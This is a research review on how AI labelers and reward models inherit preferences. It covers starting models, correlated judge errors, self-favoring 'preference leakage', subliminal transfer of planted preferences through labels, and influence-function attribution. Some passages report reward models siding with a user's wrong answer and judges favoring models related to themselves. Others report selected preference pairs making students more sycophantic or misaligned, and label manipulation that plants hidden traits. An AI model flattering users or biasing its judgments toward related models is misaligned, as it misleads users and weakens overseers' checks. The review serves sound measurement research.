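A second dictionary, covering five moral values, gave less consistent results. Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority higher as answers to both the best-thing and the worst-thing prompts. Gemma-based models did the same with words about loyalty and sanctity. It's hard to call this a difference in values, since the models could just as well be scoring certain words higher regardless of the prompt.

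Christian and colleagues then looked for the agency and communion difference in the language models themselves by comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 of the nouns. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, so it was present before any instruction tuning or preference training.

### Implicit reward scores

The difference between two language models can itself be written as a reward. Rearranging the formula for the best policy, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, gives

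$$r(x,y) = \tau \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so we can ignore it. Putting Llama's probabilities in the numerator and Gemma's in the denominator gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. No one trained either model this way; the formula only expresses their differences on the same kind of scale that a reward model uses.

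In practice, very unlikely tokens distort the raw log-ratio. Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" with probability 0.05 and Llama with probability 0.40. The log-ratio is $\ln 8$, or 2.1. A meaningless token with probabilities of $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-9}$ has a log-ratio of 6.9, though neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

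$$\tfrac12 (p+q)(\log q - \log p).$$

"Freedom" now scores 0.47, and the meaningless token scores almost exactly zero.

To test this measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words were the ten highest-scoring tokens. A few other measures did equally well, but this one has the advantage that swapping the two models only reverses the sign of the scores.

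In the comparison of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

### How long does the difference survive preference training?

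The ten existing reward models differed in size, training data and method, so Christian and colleagues trained their own for a cleaner comparison. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same settings and preference labels for both. One set of runs used the Skywork dataset, which has about 77,000 preference pairs. Another used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset.

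In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 training steps. During those steps, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The gap then stayed roughly constant for the rest of training. Across the finished reward models, the choice of dataset had little effect on the gap, but the amount of data mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to reduce the gap.

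Two exceptions make it risky to treat 100,000 pairs as a general threshold. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and training on 106,000 pairs did not close its gap with the other two. Two existing reward models, one from each of the original families, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a regularizer, an extra term in the training objective, to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text. This may also have preserved its preferences, but nobody has tested the regularizer separately.

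The training method in the controlled runs may have had a similar effect. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. Updating the whole model might remove inherited preferences with less data.

The gap may also persist because few preference pairs involve freedom or love. If one pair in a thousand is relevant, 13,000 pairs include 13 relevant ones and 106,000 include 106. The reward model would then keep its inherited preference because almost none of the labels bear on it. If this explanation is right, a few thousand labels on pairs that contrast agency with communion might remove the gap, which would be easy to test. The starting model would also matter most on subjects that raters rarely see.

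Chance during pretraining could also explain some of the difference. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a T5 model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining data. They then trained five reward models from each copy on the same preference data. At each size, the reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. But when two of them from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

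Two pretrained models can therefore produce quite different reward models even when trained on the same preference data. Random variation is a poor explanation for a pattern this consistent across 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma, although it could easily explain a difference between just two reward models. However, models in the same family aren't fully independent of each other.

### From single words to full responses

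The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes mostly from one-word answers. Christian and colleagues (2025) also searched for high-scoring answers several tokens long and found similar patterns, but preference labels usually compare whole paragraphs.

*One Bias After Another* by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on longer answers. It measured different biases, so it isn't a replication, but three of its reward models came from the same Skywork training pipeline and started from different models. A fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, started from the same Llama model as one of the three but was trained differently. The first column of figures shows how often each reward model favored a wrong answer that the user had suggested, on questions it otherwise got right. The second shows how well its preference for confident wording tracked whether it could identify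 the correct answer.

| Training | Starting model | Agrees with a wrong user | Confidence correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 0.35 |
| Skywork | Qwen3 8B | 24% | 0.18 |
| Skywork | Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 0.07 |
| Allen Institute | Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.27 |

Switching from Llama to Qwen at the same size changed the result for agreement with a wrong user by 7 points, while switching the preference training changed it by 27. For confidence, switching the starting model had about twice the effect of switching the preference training. The relative effect of the two therefore depends on the preference, so a single percentage for a whole reward model would hide a lot of variation.

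Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied trained policies instead of reward models. Christian and colleagues cite the paper as concurrent work with a similar finding. The policies answered questions about tactful speech, such as what to tell a friend whose cake deserves one star out of five. The researchers used the policies' choices among phrases like "not amazing" to estimate how much weight each policy gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing informative or kind.

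One study trained eight policies, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two feedback datasets and two algorithms. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Qwen gave more weight to being informative than Llama did, regardless of dataset or algorithm. Both models ended up more informative with UltraFeedback, which contains AI labels, than with Anthropic's human-labeled data, but the feedback did not make the two models converge.

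Only the four DPO runs are a good test of the labels, because their policies learned directly from each dataset's labels. The other four runs used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and got their rewards from the same existing reward model regardless of the dataset assigned to them. Including them may therefore understate the labels' influence. The shared reward model could also explain why all four PPO policies converged to similar values on one measure, the balance between information and kindness that a speaker wants to project.

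A starting model can influence a policy twice, through the policy's starting probabilities and through the reward model. Suppose the starting policy favors "Freedom" over "Love" by 2 to 1, and the reward model has inherited a half-point preference for "Freedom". With $\tau$ at 0.5, training multiplies the odds by $e$, so the policy ends up favoring "Freedom" by 5.4 to 1, even if no label compared the two answers. In RLAIF, a developer might blame such a preference on the AI labeler when it came from the model used to initialize the reward model.

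### What the starting model had already learned

The controlled runs and Murthy and colleagues' experiments began with instruction-tuned models. Google, Meta and Alibaba train such models on preferences as well as demonstrations, so an effect of the starting model can partly come from earlier human feedback. The agency and communion pattern probably originated in pretraining, because it appears in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, but we can't tell from this how much later training strengthened or weakened it.

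Other studies suggest that supervised training on demonstrations can matter a lot. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during training and found that supervised fine-tuning generally established these values, while preference training rarely changed them much. This agrees with the evidence that preference labels leave many of a model's earlier tendencies in place, but it suggests a larger role for demonstrations. A study that starts from an instruction-tuned model can't separate the effects of demonstrations from those of pretraining.

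Some preferences may come mostly from pretraining and others from later stages. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) compared the favorite answers of Olmo-3-7B before and after supervised fine-tuning, on prompts where the fine-tuned model had a clear bias. It also scored how robust each bias was to rewording of the prompt. The two versions shared a favorite answer 20.7% of the time for the least robust biases and 62.3% of the time for the most robust. Robust biases are therefore more likely to date from pretraining, though the favorite answer still changed after fine-tuning for more than a third of them.

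All of these experiments used models that were trained further, whereas an RLAIF labeler is often only prompted. Researchers could extend the crossed design to labelers by training several base models on the same human preference labels and then prompting each to judge the same new pairs. Comparing two companies' chatbots wouldn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the feedback they were trained on would also differ.

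A preference that a model learned in pretraining can still come from people. In 2025, Christian and colleagues found that most of the reward models they studied gave higher scores to words that are more common in English, and they suspect that this came from pretraining. If so, the scores partly reflect how often people write each word, which is a human signal even though no rater expressed it as a preference. The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" may likewise reflect different selections of human writing. The crossed design can separate the effect of new preference labels from the effect of what a model had already learned, but it can't separate human influence from non-human influence.

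## Preferences that come from the labeling model itself

Researchers can also look for preferences that AI labelers share with each other, or with related models, but not with people. Suppose five labelers from different companies all favor answers that begin by restating the question, and human raters have no preference. The labelers can't have learned this preference from those raters, though they might have learned it from other people.

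### Comparing three kinds of agreement

The simplest test is to have several people and several AI labelers judge the same pairs, then compare human–human, AI–human and AI–AI agreement. If the AI labelers share a preference that people lack, they should agree with each other more than they agree with people.

Labelers would also do this if they were merely less noisy. Suppose people and labelers all have the same underlying preference and make independent mistakes. With balanced labels, the three kappas then satisfy

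$$\kappa_{AH} = \sqrt{\kappa_{AA}\,\kappa_{HH}}.$$

If two people agree on 72% of pairs (a kappa of 0.44) and two AI labelers agree on 86% (0.72), the formula predicts that a labeler and a person will agree on 78% (0.56). AI–AI agreement is then 8 points higher than AI–human agreement, even though no labeler in this example has a preference of its own. The gap needs further explanation only if AI–human agreement is clearly below 78%.

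The 21 judges that Cao and colleagues tested agreed with each other on 74.0% of pairs and with the reference labels on 66.48%. We can't interpret this gap without knowing how often two people agree. If we treat the reference labels as human and two people agree on about 61% of such pairs, the judges' lower noise would explain the whole gap. If two people agree on 73%, it would explain almost none of it. We can't determine from the study's small set of human ratings which figure is closer to the truth.

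Even when AI–human agreement is lower than the formula predicts, the labelers may have no preference of their own. Suppose 95% of people prefer the same response on half the pairs, 60% do on the other half, and every labeler always picks the majority's choice. The formula predicts 83% AI–human agreement, but the actual rate is 77.5%. These labelers follow human opinion but don't vary as people do. Better evidence that labelers have their own preference would be pairs on which people are nearly unanimous and the labelers all pick the other response.

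*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports all three kinds of agreement for several datasets. The formula is only a rough guide here, because the judges scored single texts against written criteria rather than choosing between responses, and the human labels average several raters. The figures below are weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses. The last column shows the formula's result.

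| Dataset | AI–AI | One rater with the others | AI–human label | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in conversations (USR-TC) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.44 |

For the conversation replies, noise explains nearly all of the excess AI–AI agreement. For the essays it explains very little, because the AI judges were much harsher than the raters. In the human labels, 36.3% of the essay scores were in the top levels, while no judge in this comparison put more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed scoring conventions missing from the judges' instructions. If so, the judges agreed with each other because they all lacked those conventions, not because they shared a preference.

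### Mistakes that labelers share

Other studies use questions with an answer key to test whether models make the same mistakes. They have to correct for accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree just because both are right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models on only the questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models answering four-choice questions, the two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. The random baseline is low, however, because some wrong answers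 are more tempting than others, and people may choose the same ones.

This measure doesn't work for preference pairs, because two labelers that are both wrong must have picked the same response. An alternative is error consistency, which is kappa calculated from whether each labeler is right or wrong instead of which response it picks, so the correction for chance depends on the labelers' accuracies. If two labelers are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, we expect them to be both right or both wrong on 68% of pairs. If this actually happens on 80% of pairs, error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. When two labelers are equally accurate, error consistency is also the correlation between their errors.

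*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) extended error consistency to a measure called CAPA. CAPA uses each model's full probabilities, so labels of [0.51, 0.49] and [0.49, 0.51] count as nearly identical instead of opposite. On multiple-choice questions, it also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

The most relevant figures for RLAIF are in Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, because their judges chose between pairs of responses. Ten judges built from small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

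$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.206} \approx 3.5$$

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93% on 400 pairs, but their error correlation was 0.56. Three judges with that correlation provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Sharing a provider made little difference to the correlation, which averaged 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models.

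Errors in the reference labels could produce much of this pattern. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and accurate judges also make independent mistakes on about 4% of pairs. Each judge will appear to be 92% accurate, and the correlation between two judges' apparent errors will be about 0.45, because both look wrong on nearly all the faulty labels. The correlation between their apparent errors and those of a judge that appears 66% accurate will be only about 0.10. Hossain and colleagues found similar correlations, 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.07 between leading judges and small open ones.

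Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels. The error correlation among their ten small judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But these judges averaged about 63% accuracy, so they made too many mistakes of their own for a few faulty labels to matter much. The test is therefore weak evidence about judges that are right more than 90% of the time.

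Label errors are a less plausible explanation for the results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. The same three leading judges were 71% accurate on it, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. About a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong for label errors alone to explain this. The judges may well share a view of safety that differs from the one in the labels, although frequent disagreement among raters could produce the same results.

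Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar problem in the most confident errors of Jev, a model that returns probabilities over fixed answers without writing any text. Three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of their verdicts on those items. The baseline was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human label, so a shared tendency to score harshly doesn't explain the difference. However, 62 of the 72 errors on datasets with several raters were on items where the raters disagreed, so many of them may be defensible answers to contested questions.

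### Judges that favor related models

Shared mistakes can make a judge favor models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured each judge's similarity to the models on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

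A judge model that makes the same error as another model will accept that model's wrong answer, whether or not the judge favors familiar writing. Favoritism is harder to define in questions about style or helpfulness because they have no answer key.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied whether judges in such open-ended comparisons favor "student" models trained on text from a model related to the judge. They distinguish three relationships: the two are the same model, one inherits from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs, or both belong to the same family, as two versions of GPT do.

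GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of a pretrained model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against each other on two benchmarks. For each student, their leakage score compares the win rate from its own teacher with the win rate from the other student's teacher:

$$\frac{WR_{own} - WR_{other}}{WR_{own} + WR_{other}}$$

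They average this over the two students. If the judges are equally biased, a score of 23.6% means that each student's win rate is about 62% under its own judge and about 38% under the other.

The table shows results for Mistral 7B students that learned from GPT-4o and Gemini answers. In the inheritance rows, a model trained on the judge's answers wrote the training text for a new student.

| Relation between text generator and judge | Leakage score |
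|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These students learned from written answers, which can pass on far more of a teacher's style than preference labels can. In the condition closest to RLAIF, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the student on human-written demonstrations and used GPT-4o or Gemini only to label pairs for DPO. The leakage score fell to 5.2%.

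Much of the bias seems to involve presentation. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The same separate model did all the rewriting, so part of the drop may have come from making the answers more alike in general. The judges were poor at recognizing their own students' answers, which suggests they weren't deliberately favoring them.

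Li and colleagues could not separate the possible sources of the judges' preferences. Two GPT models share an architecture and probably much of their pretraining data, and the same company's raters may have influenced both. A preference for a certain tone or layout could come from any of these. The leakage score also includes no human judgments, so we can't use it to tell which judge is closer to what people want.

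The score also misses any preference that both judges share. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students. These results could mean that neither judge favored its own student, or that shared preferences led both to favor the same students.

A smaller analysis by Li and colleagues did include human raters. They collected pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly favored these models more often than it wrongly judged against them, by 17.8 percentage points. People didn't share this preference, at least in these pairs, but it could reflect either a general preference for something like length or a preference for GPT-4's own style.

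### Planted preferences

Finished models have complicated histories, which makes their preferences hard to trace. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a preference themselves and tracking it. Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the three steps. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats, and have it write number sequences. They filter out anything that refers to the animal. They then fine-tune a student, another copy of the same starting model, on the remaining numbers and ask it for its favorite animal. The student can pick up the teacher's preference even though the training text never mentions cats.

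Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone could do this. A neutral student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and another copy of the same model acted as the judge. The researchers calculated how much telling the judge to love a particular animal raised the probability it assigned to each sequence. For each prompt, they labeled the sequence with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. They trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

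The normally trained student gave the target animal a higher probability than the student trained on swapped labels did on 82% of question wordings for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas. Because the two students trained on identical text, the difference must come from the direction of the labels or from chance. The percentages are calculated across question wordings rather than repeated training runs, so they understate the uncertainty.

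The effect largely disappeared with ordinary labeling, where the judge saw two sequences and chose one. The figures fell to 0%, 12% and 34%, so the swapped labels usually raised the preference more. When researchers used a judge they had fine-tuned to love the animal, and kept the instruction in its prompt, the figures were 2%, 84% and 62%. Labels can therefore carry a hidden preference, but this study doesn't show that they reliably do when a developer simply asks for a choice.

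*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a setup closer to current practice, in which the student learns from scores on its own outputs. The student wrote eight lists of invented syllables or numbers at a time, and training reinforced the lists that the judge scored highest in each group of eight. Each judge preferred a particular animal, and each run was matched with another whose judge preferred a different one. Across 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of list and animal pair, the paper established a shift in the student's preference in 18, always toward the animal its judge preferred.

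The effects were small. In the median successful case, the relative likelihood of the two animal names differed by about 6% between the matching runs. The student's sampled answers changed in only two combinations. In the two cases where Kim and Choi tested the cause directly, it was clearly the difference between the judges' scores. The transfer disappeared when they replaced each judge's scores with the average of the two, although the policy moved just as far from its starting point.

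Much of the transfer to the student seems to come from the animal's name being in the judge's prompt, so the student may not be acquiring a preference in the everyday sense. Telling the judge to love an animal produced transfer in five of six combinations, but telling it to hate the animal still produced transfer toward that animal in three.

#### Why a shared starting model matters

Kim and Choi repeated the 46 combinations with judges from another model family and did not establish transfer in any of them. The new judges' scores also varied with the animal they preferred, but they gave high scores to different lists than the original judges had. A judge that prefers elephants gives high scores to lists that its own network associates with elephants. If the student began as the same model, it has the same accidental associations, so reinforcing those lists also makes "elephant" more likely.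 A different model has different associations, so reinforcing the lists it scores highly has no consistent effect on the student's preference for elephants.

The condition isn't universal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 preference pairs from a dataset of 740,000. DPO on the selected pairs made several different student models more sycophantic or more misaligned, depending on which pairs were selected. Ordinary responses contain meanings and styles that many models represent similarly, and number lists mostly lack these. A preference that transfers between model families could therefore still have started in one model.

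### Planting a pattern in human labels

Researchers could use the same design to measure recycled human feedback. They would take an existing set of human preference labels and choose a harmless feature that raters are roughly indifferent to, such as whether a response ends with a question. They would reverse enough labels that responses with the feature win 60% of the relevant pairs in one copy of the data and 40% in another. They would then train two labelers from the same base model, one on each copy, and have both label the same new pairs.

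Suppose the first labeler then prefers the feature 57% of the time and the second 45%. In log-odds, the gap between the two sets of human labels is 0.81 and the gap between the two sets of AI labels is 0.48, so the AI labels reproduce about 60% of the planted pattern. The researchers could then train a policy on each set of AI labels. Because the penalty coefficient $\tau$ also affects how strongly a policy favors the feature, they should compare these policies with ones trained directly on the edited human labels.

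Kim and Choi's experiment already includes part of this design. In half of their combinations, they gave the judge a preference for an animal through preference fine-tuning instead of an instruction, and 8 of the 23 valid combinations of these showed transfer. However, the preference they introduced was not a pattern from ordinary human feedback.

Other planted-preference studies suggest two useful controls. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compares each student with a matched one trained on data without the trait, and tests unrelated prompts to check whether the animal's name has become more likely everywhere. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquire traits that are similar but not identical to the teacher's. A labeler trained to favor closing questions might instead come to favor any offer of further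 help, and researchers who counted only question marks would underestimate what it had learned.

The result would apply to the planted feature, not to human feedback as a whole. An obvious feature that appears in many pairs probably passes through more easily than a subtle or rare one, so the researchers should plant several. They should also repeat the last step with a policy from another model family. If the feature still passes through, it doesn't depend on accidental associations shared only by models with the same starting point.

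### What a shared preference can mean

When researchers plant a model-specific preference, there is a fairly strong case for treating it as non-human signal. Nobody who wrote the pretraining text or rated responses asked for a list of numbers that makes a model like elephants. Preferences that researchers didn't plant might similarly arise from a model's architecture or random seed, and a labeler could pass them on even if no human ever held them.

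But a preference found in only one company's models could also come from the human feedback used to train them. Companies hire different raters and give them different instructions. If one company's raters liked cheerful openings, its models might favor them even if other companies' models and the raters in a later study did not. The same-family bias that Li and colleagues found is compatible with this explanation.

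Preferences shared by different companies' models are just as ambiguous. The developers may have used the same public preference data, in which case the shared preference comes from human feedback. They may also have trained on text from the same popular chatbot, in which case the preference may come from human feedback that passed through that chatbot. Similar pretraining text could also produce a shared preference without any feedback.

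Perplexity's Decider, one of the judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, trained partly on human ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and its released code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label synthetic examples. On HelpSteer2 responses, it matched the human labels 63.1% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the best of the three language-model judges in the main comparison. Its training on those ratings may explain the difference, but the Decider also did much better on learner essays, and the researchers have no explanation for that.

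Hossain and colleagues tested whether preference training itself makes judges' errors more alike. After reinforcement learning on preference pairs, the average error correlation among six small judges fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 pairs, so this is weak evidence about RLHF at a large company. The experiment also didn't test whether companies' models become more alike when they learn from the same raters.

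Comparing labeling models with several groups of people would be more informative. Where current models agree with each other but not with current human raters, researchers could check whether older human preference datasets show the same pattern. A match would make it more plausible that the models' preference came from earlier human feedback, but wouldn't prove it. Researchers could also test base models whose pretraining ended before chatbot text was common online. If those models show the preference once they can judge reliably, it probably didn't need human feedback to develop.

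## Tracing labels back to training data

By planting a preference, researchers can measure how much of one pattern, chosen in advance, reaches the AI labels. Data attribution starts with a label that a model has already given and estimates how that label would have changed if certain examples had been missing from the training data.

In the wool jumper example, the labeler gave response A a probability of 0.70, which is a log-odds of ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. The goal is to estimate how much these log-odds would change if researchers removed the human preference labels from the labeler's training. Log-odds suit this better than the labeler's choice because they change smoothly with the parameters, whereas the choice stays the same until it flips.

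Researchers could find how an AI labeler's output changes without certain training labels by training it again without them. Influence functions instead estimate this change from the finished model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to measure how much a fitted model depends on individual observations, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

### The influence estimate

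Suppose the labeler's parameters $\theta$ minimize the average loss $L$ over $n$ training examples. Let $S$ be the group of human preference labels, $\ell_i$ the loss on example $i$, and $f$ the log-odds for A over B. Now give every example in $S$ a weight of $1+\varepsilon$ instead of 1. At the new minimum, the gradient of the reweighted loss must be zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla \ell_i(\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

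Differentiating this at $\varepsilon = 0$ tells us how fast the parameters move as the weight changes:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla \ell_i.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. Removing the group corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1$. If we assume the parameters keep moving at the same rate all the way there, the log-odds change by

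$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla \ell_i.$$

The sum on the right adds up the loss gradients of the human labels, measured at the finished model's parameters. Removing these labels would move the parameters in a direction that increases the loss on them. A label that the model fits perfectly has a gradient near zero, so it adds almost nothing to the estimate, even if the model learned a lot from it earlier in training.

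The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters. The change is small where many other examples constrain a parameter, because the loss curves sharply there, and large where few do. The gradient of $f$ then picks out the part of the change that affects this pair, since a parameter change can alter how the labeler judges poetry without altering its preference about the jumper. The factor $1/n$ is the weight of one example in the average loss.

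Removing a preference pair takes away its two responses as well as the human verdict. To isolate the verdict, researchers could keep the pair and replace its label with 0.5. When the loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(z_i)$, as it is for DPO and for a Bradley–Terry reward model, this replacement changes the loss gradient by exactly $\tfrac12\nabla z_i$, and the estimate becomes

$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{2n}\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla z_i.$$

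This version is closer to the strict definition of recycled human feedback and is the counterpart of a comparison with a labeler trained on scrambled labels. It also gives weight to labels that the model already fits well.

### Ten items and one parameter

A labeler with one parameter shows how the estimate behaves. Let the parameter $\theta$ be the log-odds for A, and suppose training fits it to ten items with values $y$, using the squared loss $\tfrac12(\theta - y)^2$. Four items are human feedback with $y = 1$, and six are pretraining text with $y = 0.5$. The best fit is the average of these values, 0.7. Without the feedback it would be 0.5, so removing the feedback lowers the log-odds by 0.2 and the probability of A from 67% to 62%.

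The loss gradient for each feedback item is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so the four gradients sum to −1.2. The curvature is 1 and $f$ is the parameter itself, so the influence estimate is −1.2 / 10 = −0.12.

The estimate is 40% too small because it uses the curvature from all ten items, including the four removed. Dividing −1.2 by the six remaining items gives the right answer. In this example, the estimate always falls short by the share of the data removed. When a single feedback item is removed, the estimate is −0.030 and the true change is −0.033. Influence functions are therefore less accurate for a large group of examples, such as all the human feedback in a training stage, than for a few.

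A second-order term improves the estimate in the ten-item example, adding −0.048 to bring it to −0.168. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) argues that an earlier correction of this kind covers only how the parameters shift, and leaves out how the target responds to the shift. Its own method adds a term for each pair of examples in the group, and the paper reports that this substantially outperforms earlier influence-based methods. Human preference labels are a natural case for such a correction because thousands of them may train a model toward the same preference, such as favoring lists. Removing one of those labels then changes very little, while removing all of them could change a lot.

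### Why influences are not shares

The six text items in the example each have a loss gradient of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Their combined influence is +0.12, which cancels the −0.12 for feedback. They cancel because the loss gradients of all the training examples sum to zero at a minimum of the loss. The influences of all the data on any output then sum to zero as well, so we can't divide them by their total to get a percentage.

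A share needs a baseline. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, takes a model with no data as the baseline and calculates the Shapley value of each training example. If an untrained labeler has log-odds of zero, the ten items produce these contributions:

| Method | Feedback | Text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Retraining without the source | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
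| Shapley value with two groups | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Data Shapley with ten items | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

With two groups, feedback raises the log-odds from 0 to 1 if it is added first and from 0.5 to 0.7 if it is added second. The average increase is 0.6, or 86% of the total of 0.7. Treating the ten items separately raises the figure to 94%, although the data and the labeler are the same.

The baseline matters even more. If the untrained labeler had log-odds of 0.5 for A, perhaps because A came first, only 0.2 would be left to explain. The two-group method would then attribute 0.35 to feedback and −0.15 to text, or 175% and −75% of that 0.2.

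Retraining without the feedback takes one extra training run, not counting repeats. Data Shapley takes far more because an exact calculation needs a run for every subset of the data. Ten items have 1,024 subsets, and each additional item doubles that number. A developer with three data sources could treat each source as a single item, which would take eight runs.

*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation to get scores that add up. An example's score measures how much closer the example moves the parameters to their final values. The scores in a batch sum to the batch's total, and the totals over the whole run sum to the squared distance between the first and last parameters. The baseline is the model at the start of training. But a large step toward the final parameters may have no effect on the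 jumper label, and an example's score also depends on which other examples were in its batch.

### Attribution on preference data

Most work on preference data uses attribution to find bad labels. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, reversed 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses, and used the pairs to train a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. They then estimated how much each training pair raised or lowered the loss on 2,629 other pairs, in which the preferred response was helpful and short.

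Ranking the training pairs by this estimate separated the reversed labels from the rest with an AUC of 0.80. When Min and colleagues instead reversed 4.17% of labels to favor sycophantic responses, the AUC was 0.711. Methods based on the reward model's confidence, or on how unusual a pair looked, reached about 0.6.

The method also worked on labels that nobody had tampered with. People checked the 100 original pairs that the estimate ranked as most harmful and judged 47 mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Performance depends on the comparison set. The AUC fell to 0.620 when Min and colleagues took their comparison pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2.

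These tests show that influence estimates can rank labels usefully, but estimates can rank labels well and still be too large or too small. In the ten-item example, multiplying every estimate by a hundred would leave the AUC unchanged. Min and colleagues couldn't compare their estimates with exact influences, which require too much computation for a model of this size. But they retrained the reward model after reversing the labels that looked most harmful, and its accuracy on the comparison sets improved.

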